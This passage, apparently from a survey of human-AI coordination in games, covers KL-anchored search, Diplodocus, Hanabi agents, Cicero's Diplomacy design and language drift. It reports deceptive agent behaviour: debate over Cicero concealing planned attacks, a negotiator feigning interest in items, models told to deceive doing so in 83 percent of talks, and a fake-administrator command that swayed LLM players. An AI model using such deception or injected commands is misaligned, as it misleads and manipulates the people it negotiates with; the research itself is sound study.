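The driving game shows how the penalty affects equilibrium selection. Suppose the anchor comes from drivers who keep left 90 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized game has only one equilibrium, in which each driver keeps left about 98 percent of the time. A driver who always kept right would incur a penalty of $0.5 \ln 10 \approx 1.15$, which exceeds the payoff of 1 for a safe pass.

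When $\lambda$ falls below about 0.18, a second stable equilibrium appears. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for always keeping right is only 0.23, and both drivers in this equilibrium keep right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Agents that start from human play would still settle on the left, but if training moved them to the second equilibrium, the penalty would not bring them back.

The theorems about piKL do not rule out this kind of failure. Jacob and colleagues prove that in a game with any number of players, the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor eventually falls to at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the player's payoff. A player could always have copied the anchor and incurred no penalty, so a no-regret player's penalties cannot exceed its gain in payoff. But this bound can be very loose. The payoff from a whole game of Diplomacy is at most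 1, so $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a bound of 10, which an agent could satisfy while always making a move that people make once in 22,000 turns.

The proofs of convergence to a Nash equilibrium cover only two-player zero-sum games. For these games, Jacob and colleagues show that the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to $\lambda$. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that the latest policies, not just their averages, converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalized game. In other games, piKL keeps the no-regret property for the penalized payoffs, so joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalized game. These other games may have several equilibria, as the driving game shows.

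### Stronger play that still predicts people

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on no-press Diplomacy by adding search to a clone of human players. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With a smaller weight of $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5 percent more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 percent more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders, and HumanDNVI-NPU, whose training started from human games, predicted 37.8 percent.

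In chess, adding search even improved predictions of human moves. Maia is a model that imitates human players, and the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 percent of their moves without search. A search that favoured the moves Maia rated as likely raised accuracy to 54.3 percent, but favouring them too weakly lowered it to 52.4 percent. People look ahead when they play, and a model that imitates them without searching cannot fully reproduce this. The gains were largest for strong players, who probably plan further ahead.

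### Planning for a population of players

Using a single value of $\lambda$ treats all players as equally likely to depart from the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution in DiL-piKL. Every simulated player draws a value of $\lambda$ from this distribution in each round of the search. Players with high values behave much like the clone, while those with low values calculate more and make fewer bad moves. The agent plans for this mixed population but chooses its own move with a low $\lambda$.

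The method therefore needs a range of values for the other players and a value for the agent. If all the values were very large, the agent would copy the clone. If all were zero, it would compute an ordinary equilibrium without human data. With very large values for the others and zero for itself, it would play a best response to the clone. DiL-piKL lies between these extremes. In most turns of Diplomacy, it drew the simulated players' values from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and used 0.0001 for the agent's play. The researchers used higher values on the first turn to get more varied and human-like openings.

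In Overcooked, a best response to a clone worked better with people than self-play did, but such a response can exploit bad moves that clones make and people would avoid. In the example above, the clone makes the third move 35 percent of the time. Suppose another player can either set a trap that earns 1 if the clone makes this move and nothing otherwise, or take a safe option worth 0.2. The trap is the best response to the clone because it earns 0.35 on average. Against a player who follows the $\lambda = 0.1$ policy, it earns less than 0.001.

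Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that a best response to a clone may learn odd moves that are unfamiliar to the clone and happen to make it play better, but would confuse a person. Their Hanabi clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself, while a best response to it averaged 23.19 points with the clone. They suspected that the higher score came partly from exploiting the clone's quirks.

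An agent that expects clone-like play for the rest of the game can also misjudge its position. Diplomacy players can sometimes hold a defensive line indefinitely if they give exactly the right orders every turn. A clone is likely to make a mistake, so an agent that plans with it undervalues such positions.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the equilibrium search in DORA's training loop with DiL-piKL and kept the anchor fixed throughout. They called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with simulated players whose $\lambda$ was 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with players whose $\lambda$ was 0.01 or 0.1.

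They compared the agents in 1,000 games each against a mixed population of eight other agents, then entered four of them in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The table gives average scores in percent. Equally strong players would average 14.3 percent.

| Agent | Among other agents | Among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 | 1 |
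| HumanDNVI-NPU | 20 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 18 | 23 | 6 |
| HumanDNVI | 15 | – | – |
| DORA | 13 | 13 | 32 |

The first column may favour Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the population also used DiL-piKL. The tournament is a better test. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The organizers paid the human players by the hour to give them less reason to collude. The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, and come from a rating system that accounts for opponents' strength and the country each player controlled.

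The tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Each agent played only 50 games, and its score had a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The researchers note that the results also do not clearly separate Diplodocus from the best response to a clone. The contractor running the tournament ended some of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger and hard to explain by chance.

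As training continued, Diplodocus-High's score against six human-like opponents rose considerably, and its predictions of orders in held-out human games remained accurate. DORA and HumanDNVI, which drifted away from human play, did far worse on both measures.

In the same blind review in which experts criticized DORA, all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. Their comments on the best response to a clone fit the concern about odd moves. One said it signalled friendship to everybody at once, which gave nobody a reason to trust it, and another said it often gave nonsensical support. Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to players who had already turned it down.

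### The same idea in Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues built a Hanabi agent in three steps.

1. They cloned human players from 235,000 games on Board Game Arena, then used piKL search with several values of $\lambda$ to generate games at different skill levels. A new model trained on these games averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points with itself, depending on the skill level.
2. They trained a best response to that model. When choosing a move, the agent adds $0.1 \ln \tau(a)$ to its estimate of the move's value, where $\tau$ is the original clone. A move that people make once in a thousand times must therefore promise 0.62 points more than one they make half the time.
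3. During play, they added a search that penalizes departures from the trained agent's usual moves. The agent overrides its habits only to avoid a serious mistake.

They then recruited 56 people with a wide range of experience. Each played one game with a human expert, one with this agent and one with an ordinary best response to the clone. They had no chance to talk first and did not know who their partners were. The average scores were:

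| Partner | All 56 people | The 14 experts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.54 | 23.14 |
| Best response to the clone | 16.73 | 16.93 |
| piKL agent | 17.18 | 19.29 |

Both agents did better than the human experts when playing with the full group, but two experts playing together did far better than either agent playing with an expert. Experts share well-known conventions, and the training data contains few of their games because many of them play on other websites. The difference between the two agents was not statistically significant.

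In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32 and 23 percent of games, respectively (p = 0.058). These results suggest that the penalty helps, but they don't show which of the three steps matters, because the researchers could not afford to test each one separately with people.

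### How little human data can settle a convention

The Hanabi agent learned from hundreds of thousands of games, but choosing between conventions can take far less data than learning to play well. If everyone drives on the same side of the road, watching one driver is enough to learn which side.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used this idea to guide self-play. Agents train with copies as usual, but each agent's objective also includes

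$$\lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a small set of situations and actions observed in the group the agent will join. This term rewards the agent for giving high probability to the observed actions. There is no cloned anchor policy, and the agent learns how to act in all other situations through self-play.

They first tried this in a traffic game where ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision. Ordinary self-play produced agents that drove on the left in some runs and on the right in others. When self-play was given 20 observations, two for each agent, it learned the convention of the group the agent would join. Behavioural cloning from the same observations did not produce competent drivers.

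In a second game, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Cloning was enough to train the speaker, whose policy consists of only three choices. The listener also had to learn how to move, and needed self-play as well as the observations.

A few observations can also lead agents to a convention that they would not find through self-play. In a stag hunt, two players each earn 5 if they reach a stag together, and either can collect plants worth 1 alone. Early in training, a partner rarely arrives at the stag at the right time, so agents learn to collect plants. Agents did not learn to hunt together in any of the ordinary self-play runs, but they often did when trained with the new method and a moderate amount of data from agents that hunted.

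Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for a simpler learning rule in which two players take turns switching to their best response. If following a convention becomes more attractive as the partner follows it more closely, starting from observed actions never makes the right convention harder to reach, and some observations make it easier. The proof assumes that the group is already playing an equilibrium, which may not be true of real people, particularly if their skill levels differ. Lerer and Peysakhovich also warn that a permanent reward for matching the data can create new equilibria, and suggest reducing it to zero during training.

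### Driving with a small anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the amount of human data used to train the anchor for their simulated cars. With anchors trained on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, the cars caused collisions in 1.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 percent of tests among replayed human drivers, respectively. A purely imitative model trained on 52 days of data caused collisions in 1.6 percent. The cars had 20 billion simulated steps to learn how to drive, so they needed the human data mainly to learn which style of driving to adopt.

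The anchor made the cars slower and the remaining collisions less severe. Cars trained without an anchor took an average of 38 steps to complete a trip, and those trained with one took 64. The share of the agent's collisions in which its speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 percent. But the anchored cars still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of trips in the 200 hardest situations. Tests with replayed drivers also cannot measure how well people and the cars would drive together on a real road.

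Other driving researchers have used larger models of human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) combines a KL penalty with a reward for actions that are likely under a model of human driving. The model provides feedback at every step, whereas goals and collisions provide it only occasionally.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

A good value of $\lambda$ in one game may be useless in another, because $\lambda$ is measured in units of payoff. The first step of the Hanabi method used values from 1 to 10 in a game worth up to 25 points, while Diplodocus used much smaller values in a game worth at most 1. If every payoff in a game were multiplied by ten, $\lambda$ would also have to be multiplied by ten to get the same policy.

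Recent experiments agree that a very small penalty can let an agent drift, but not on whether this makes it stronger:

- In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues found that policies with $\lambda$ at 0 or 0.01 moved much further from the human clone than those with larger values. With stronger penalties, the divergence fell during training after an initial rise.
- *DyDexHandover* (2025) trained a robot to throw objects from one hand to the other. Success in training was highest without a penalty, but the robot used unnatural throws that suited only the training objects. The researchers chose a value of 0.2 as a compromise.
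- *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) penalized a chess network for leaving its starting policy and tested it on 100,000 puzzles. The error rate was 6.15 percent for the starting policy and 5.94 percent after training without a penalty, and it was lower than both at moderate values, between about 0.003 and 0.03.
- *Faynt* (2026) compared penalties of 0.003 and 0.01 in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. None of six sets of matches showed a clear difference in lives won and lost, though the agent with the smaller penalty took less damage in three of them.

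A moderate penalty can make an agent stronger, as it did in Diplomacy, or weaker, as it did in the robot's training. The outcome probably depends on whether the anchor steers training away from mistakes or from good but unusual actions. These experiments measured strength or closeness to an anchor, neither of which shows how well an agent works with people. For instance, the two Diplodocus agents trained with very different penalties and scored almost the same, but the experts found them quite different to work with.

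### Limits of the anchor

A poor anchor can make an agent worse. Anchored to only 10 minutes of human driving, Cornelisse and colleagues' cars caused fewer collisions than cars without an anchor, but their rate of successful trips fell from 96.7 to 94.1 percent. In Hanabi, Fukushima and Puphal's small clone had lost the rarer human conventions, and penalizing an agent for departing from such a clone would not restore them.

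Training a human model through self-play first can reduce the amount of human data it needs. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained a network through self-play in many Overcooked kitchens, then fine-tuned it on human games. Because the network could already cook, it only had to learn from the human data how people differ from a skilled agent. The resulting models were more realistic than those cloned from scratch, and agents trained with them usually cooperated better with simulated people. The approach assumes that people act more like a skilled agent than a random one, which may not hold for beginners or for people whose conventions self-play does not find.

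An anchor also reflects the habits of the people who supplied the data. Cars anchored to British drivers would be penalized for keeping right in France, where everyone else does. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) addresses a milder version of this problem by running self-play on a new city's roads with a penalty for departing from a policy from the old city. The penalty discourages cars from dropping actions that were common in the old city, while the rewards for reaching goals safely allow them to adapt. But cars can learn a local custom from those rewards only if ignoring it causes trouble in simulation, which it may not if all the simulated cars share the old city's habits.

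The penalty can also prevent an agent from making better moves than people do, especially when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose a Diplomacy agent finds an excellent move that people make once in a million turns. At Diplodocus's usual playing value of 0.0001, always choosing this move incurs a penalty of only 0.0014, so the move is worthwhile if it raises the expected score by more than that. One expert saw Diplodocus-Low make moves that were stronger than a human's and that no human would be expected to make. At 0.01, the lower of the two values used to train Diplodocus-High, the move would have to raise the expected score by about 0.14, which is as much as an average player scores in a whole game.

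## Cicero, which had to negotiate in English

Diplodocus did well with people by staying close to the way they move. In the full game of Diplomacy, players also have to talk. Before each turn, any two players can exchange private messages, and no promise is binding. Meta built an agent called Cicero for this version, and Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

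### Why self-play would not find English

A message in Diplomacy moves no units. It affects the score only through what its reader does next. Suppose copies of an agent have learned to use "support" and "attack" as people do. If they all swapped the two words in everything they wrote and read, they would make the same moves and earn the same scores. The same holds for any relabelling $\sigma$ of their messages:

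$$J(\sigma(\pi), \ldots, \sigma(\pi)) = J(\pi, \ldots, \pi),$$

where $J$ is a player's expected score and $\sigma(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ with its messages relabelled. English is one of an enormous number of codes that earn exactly the same score, so an agent that starts from scratch has practically no chance of settling on it.

The methods that helped strangers coordinate in Hanabi don't solve this problem. Off-belief learning can build on the literal meaning that Hanabi's rules give each hint. Diplomacy's rules give messages no meaning, so an agent would learn nothing from its partners' messages if it assumed they were written at random. Training with many kinds of partner doesn't help either. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) argue that no set of partners could be diverse enough to cover a space of codes as large as language.

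Cicero therefore had to learn English from people. The website webDiplomacy supplied 125,261 games, 40,408 of which contained a total of about 12.9 million messages. The team started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and trained it further to predict the next message in these games.

### Tying words to plans

A model that only imitates messages may promise support that the agent does not plan to give. Cicero's team connected messages to plans through "intents", which are sets of planned orders for the sender and recipient of a message. They trained the model on human messages paired with the orders each one implied. During play, a planning program supplied the orders, and the model wrote a message to match.

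There is no record of what the sender of a human message planned, and the orders a player finally gave are a poor substitute because the player may have lied or changed their mind. The team instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5 percent of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point and added a made-up line from each player, "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted what the two would do if they had just agreed. On a test set of 194 messages, 97 percent of the time its predictions contained the orders the researchers had identified by hand, compared with 77 percent for a simpler version.

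Two expert players on the team then rated messages written for 126 game situations. With intents, 93 percent of the messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83 percent without intents, and 37 percent were notably good, compared with 29 percent.

### One turn, step by step

In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England. It has just proposed a truce, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. When England replies, Cicero goes through these steps:

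1. Predict everyone's moves. A clone of human players reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely each set of orders is. Its estimates serve as the anchor policy.
2. Plan. Cicero runs DiL-piKL, the search with a KL penalty toward human play, separately with each of the other six players. It takes them one at a time because conversations are private, and Italy can't react to a deal it has not heard about. Cicero then combines the six predictions and picks its best orders, with a small penalty for orders that seem unlikely given the conversation. Orders with an anchor probability of 1 percent must raise its expected share of the final score by about 0.012 more than orders with a probability of 50 percent.
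3. Choose intents. For itself, Cicero uses the orders it now plans to give. For England, it considers orders that England might plausibly give and that people might plausibly discuss, and selects the ones that are best for Cicero.
4. Write. The language model produces candidate messages that fit the intents, the board and the conversation so far.
5. Filter. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in live games they rejected 53 percent of candidates. Another check removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's moves, and drops the three worst of eight candidates if the differences are large enough.
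6. Replan. Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn it gives the orders from its latest plan.

The paper shows three possible replies from England. If England agrees to leave, Cicero estimates an 85 percent chance that England will retreat, withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England says it can't trust Cicero, Cicero estimates about a 90 percent chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees on the condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

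The clone alone would have been much easier to fool. In another example, it gave a 94 percent chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then sent England the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had not agreed. The clone now gave an 85 percent chance that the army would go to Belgium. In human games, people send such messages after a real agreement, and the clone had learned to associate the message with the move without accounting for the agreement that causes both. The planning step corrects this by checking whether the move would benefit England.

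### What Cicero learned from self-play

Most of Cicero learned only from human data:

| Part of Cicero | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Message writer | Internet text, then human messages |
| Models that label and propose intents | Human games and messages |
| Nonsense filters | Human messages and corrupted or machine-written imitations |
| Decisions about whom to message | Human games, plus hand-written rules |
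| Anchor policy that reads conversations | Human games and messages |
| Estimates of each position's value, and a policy that ignores messages | Self-play with a KL penalty toward a clone of human moves |

The agents exchanged no messages during self-play, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. The team relied instead on the effect that talking has on people's moves. For example, Germany might support a French move into either Ruhr or Munich, and France will usually attack the province Germany supports because the two have agreed on it privately. A separate clone for each player would lose this link, just as averaging two drivers' policies separately loses the match between their choices. The team therefore anchored self-play to a single clone that predicted all seven players' moves together.

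This helped against opponents who coordinated with one another. An agent using value estimates from the new method averaged 55 percent against six such opponents, compared with 47 percent when using estimates from the method that trained Diplodocus. Against opponents who acted independently, the agent did worse with the new estimates, at 22 percent rather than 26 percent.

### Forty games in an online league

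Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The other players did not know that one of them was an AI until the research was over. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. This time, one player voiced a suspicion after a game, but nobody exposed Cicero.

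Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. The second figure follows from the first, because the scores in each game add up to 100 percent and six opponents share what Cicero doesn't win. Cicero scored 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player ahead of it averaged 35 percent over 11 games.

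To find out which parts mattered, Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one version of Cicero played six agents that imitated human moves and messages. These are the average scores, in percent, with standard errors of 1 to 2 points:

| Version of Cicero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0 |
| Value estimates learned only from human games | 25.8 |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8 |
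| No intents and no filters | 35.5 |
| Sends no messages | 13.7 |
| Neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8 |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4 |

Self-play added about six points. The results for messages are harder to interpret. Cicero lost more than half its score when it sent no messages, but removing the parts that keep its messages sensible did not lower its score, because the agent then sent more of them. The imitators it played against had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with anyone who wrote a lot. The talkative version scored only 15.7 percent against six copies of Cicero, which did not make this mistake. Brown and colleagues warn that tests with imitators may not reliably measure the quality of an agent's dialogue.

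To measure what the messages achieved in the league games, the team compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before anyone had spoken. Talking raised the number of supports that matched another player's actual move from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

### Did it win by persuasion or by tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's negotiating was as good as its results. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero controlled the remaining countries. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have been expected to win about 14 if all the players were equally good. It also usually held more territory than people playing the same country. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy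 they were almost level.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before each round of messages. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not planned. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages. When the recipient was human, people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time and Cicero 10.9 percent.

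Distrust may partly explain this difference. Unlike the league players, these participants knew they were playing with a bot and became good at recognizing it. They may have rejected suggestions from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person.

The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Messages about game actions were worth only 0.2 supply centres more than messages drawn at random from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. But Cicero is hard to influence by talking, as Brown and colleagues had already found, so we can learn little from these games about the value of messages to people.

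Tactics probably account for most of Cicero's strength. Diplodocus scored 26 to 27 percent among people without sending any messages, about the same as Cicero in the league, though the players and formats differed. The best test would be a silent Cicero playing against people who can talk to one another, but neither set of human games included one. Cicero might persuade poorly because, as its designers acknowledge, it considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how the message might build or damage a relationship over the whole game.

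### Was it honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes a stronger claim, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagree. In their survey *AI Deception* (2023), they call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse it of premeditated deception, including planning a fake alliance to trick a player into leaving themselves undefended.

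The design supports the original claim up to a point. Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned to give at that moment, even though this risked revealing an attack. But there are several ways it could still mislead people:

- It replanned after every message, so it could sincerely promise support and drop the plan a minute later without telling anyone.
- The language model sometimes contradicted the plan. In tests, the filter for this caught 65 percent of contradictions.
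- The filter that estimated a message's effect on the score was meant to stop Cicero from revealing compromising plans to an adversary. Cicero could therefore plan an attack and avoid mentioning it.

The charge that Cicero planned its betrayals in advance is harder to reconcile with its design, because its planner did not work out how a friendly message now might set up a betrayal several turns later. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people. That model could have reproduced the friendly talk that often comes before a betrayal in human games. If the planner then chose to attack when the chance arose, the victim would see little difference from a betrayal planned in advance.

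The post *we need to talk about cicero* complains that the original paper did not mention any misbehaviour. The paper does acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans, but describes these as mistakes rather than dishonesty.

Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to count broken commitments, where a player agreed to give an order and then did not. They found broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2 percent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. This suggests that Cicero kept its commitments at least as well as people did, but only about half of the cases the program flagged were genuine. The program also could not detect false offers of alliance, which Park and colleagues allege Cicero made.

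People nevertheless thought Cicero was less honest. They marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Their suspicions are weak evidence of dishonesty, since they correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. They also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5 percent of their messages, compared with 2 percent of those to other people.

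Cicero seems to have told few outright lies for a Diplomacy player. But it could plan to attack an ally and filter out messages that would reveal the plan, so the claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" is too strong.

### Diplomacy agents since Cicero

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each benchmarked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, but the instructions also had a large effect. Prompts urging Devstral-Small to attack raised its wins as France from three in ten games to nine in ten.

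Some tactics that worked on these models would probably fail with people. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over the other players, all copies of Mistral-Small that regarded it as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better on them than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege" worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest appeal and changed attitudes more than twice as much. An agent trained against such opponents could learn to rely on this trick, just as a best response to a clone can exploit the clone's quirks.

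No Diplomacy agent since Cicero appears to have combined self-play training with tests against people. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version of Diplomacy without messages and tested it against other agents, including Cicero. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared models with and without a negotiation phase, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) studied how language models negotiate differently from people. Duffy and colleagues mention one language-model agent that learned through self-play, Richelieu (2024).

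### Negotiating with people in a simpler game

The largest recent test of models negotiating with people in a group is *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which simplifies the board game Risk to make negotiation matter more than tactics. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and can send troops to help an opponent, but agreements are not binding.

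The researchers ran over 1,100 games. In 82 of them, one of 40 human participants played against three language models. People won 41.5 percent of these games. Models drawn from a mixed pool of six won 22.0 percent from the same starting positions, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent.

People bargained harder than the models. They accepted 56.3 percent of deals without a counteroffer, versus 67.6 percent for the mixed pool, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). They also promised troops in far fewer deals. According to the paper's abstract, people were significantly less reliable partners too, but the detailed results support this only in part. People kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the mixed pool kept 70.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 percent,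 was significant.

The researchers then changed the models' instructions and tested them against other models from 162 starting positions:

| Instruction | Win rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3 |
| Deal with only one partner | 16.7 |
| Standard instructions | 22.2 |
| Bargain harder | 30.9 |
| Seek more support | 30.9 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7 |

With the last instruction, the model sent a deceptive message in 83 percent of negotiations, up from 21 percent, judging by its private reasoning. The instruction worked against models that usually accept the first offer, but it might gain less against people, who bargain harder.

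None of these models was trained on the game. O'Neill and colleagues see training as the natural next step, but warn that self-play may not teach a model to deal with opponents whose goals and weaknesses differ from its own.

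## Language models that train or coordinate with copies of themselves

Cicero had to learn English from people because self-play would almost certainly not have found it. A pretrained language model can already write English before self-play begins, so self-play only has to preserve that ability. But the reward in a negotiation usually depends only on the deal, so, as in Diplomacy, copies that all change the meaning of a word in the same way earn the same rewards as before but would mislead a person.

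Researchers call this kind of change language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it in dialogue agents that first learn from human text and then train in a simulator to complete tasks. The agents slowly lose the grammar and meaning of human language. Meaning can drift even when grammar stays correct. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game that rewarded agents only for communicating successfully. Adding a reward for sentences that a language model rated as likely reduced the drift somewhat, but did not stop words from drifting away from their original meanings.

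### Deal or No Deal

The negotiation game that Liao and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 comes from an earlier study of self-play in English, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning.

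When both negotiators learned at once, their language diverged from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed as the original imitator. They also trained the learner on human dialogues once after every four reinforcement-learning updates. This setup was closer to learning a best response to a clone than to ordinary self-play. The researchers also tested a lookahead method, which simulates how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages and sends the one with the highest expected score.

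The table gives each model's average score followed by its partner's.

| Model | With the imitator | With people | Deals reached with people (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3 |
| Imitator with lookahead | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with lookahead | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2 |

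Reinforcement learning helped a great deal against the imitator, but with people it helped only in completed deals. In those, the agent with lookahead averaged 8.0 points and the imitator 6.2. Lewis and colleagues claim more broadly that their reinforcement-learning agents outperformed the imitator in negotiations with people. The agent with lookahead had learned to bargain hard with a partner that gave in easily, and people were less willing to accept its terms. It had also learned to pretend to want items it did not value, so it could give them up later as a "compromise".

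### Holding a model to its original language

Later researchers tried other ways to keep agents' language close to English. Lu and colleagues regularly copy the agent, train the copy to complete the task, and then have the original agent imitate the copy's output. In their experiments, this reduced drift and improved task completion. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, let a fixed language model write candidate sentences and used the reward only to learn which one to pick. Of the methods they tested, this worked best with people, but it depends on the fixed model writing a useful sentence.

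A common method for today's models is a KL penalty toward the original model. If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for the text $y$. This has the same form as the piKL objective, with the original language model as the anchor policy. With a fixed partner, the best policy is therefore again proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\lambda)$.

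A property of the KL divergence shows why this discourages drift. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses it to group a model's responses into classes. If we group negotiations by the deal $d$ they lead to, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_d \pi(d) \ln \frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(d)} + \sum_d \pi(d)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid d) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid d)\big).$$

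The first part penalizes the model for reaching some deals more often than the original model would, and the second penalizes it for wording them differently. Since the reward depends only on the deal, the best policy reaches good deals more often but words each one as the original model would have, which makes the second part zero.

This reasoning assumes that the partner interprets messages in a fixed way. A partner that is also being trained may learn a code, and training will then favor the code over English if it earns enough extra reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$, always using a phrase that the original model writes once in a million times incurs a penalty of $0.1 \ln 10^6$, or about 1.4 points. A useful code could earn that much extra in a game with a maximum score of 10 points.

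The penalty also weakens if the reference model is updated during training. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If the rewards stay the same, the policy after $m$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(mR(y)/\lambda)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the first reference. Ten rounds at $\lambda = 1$ therefore allow as much change as one round at $\lambda = 0.1$.

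### Drift without a partner

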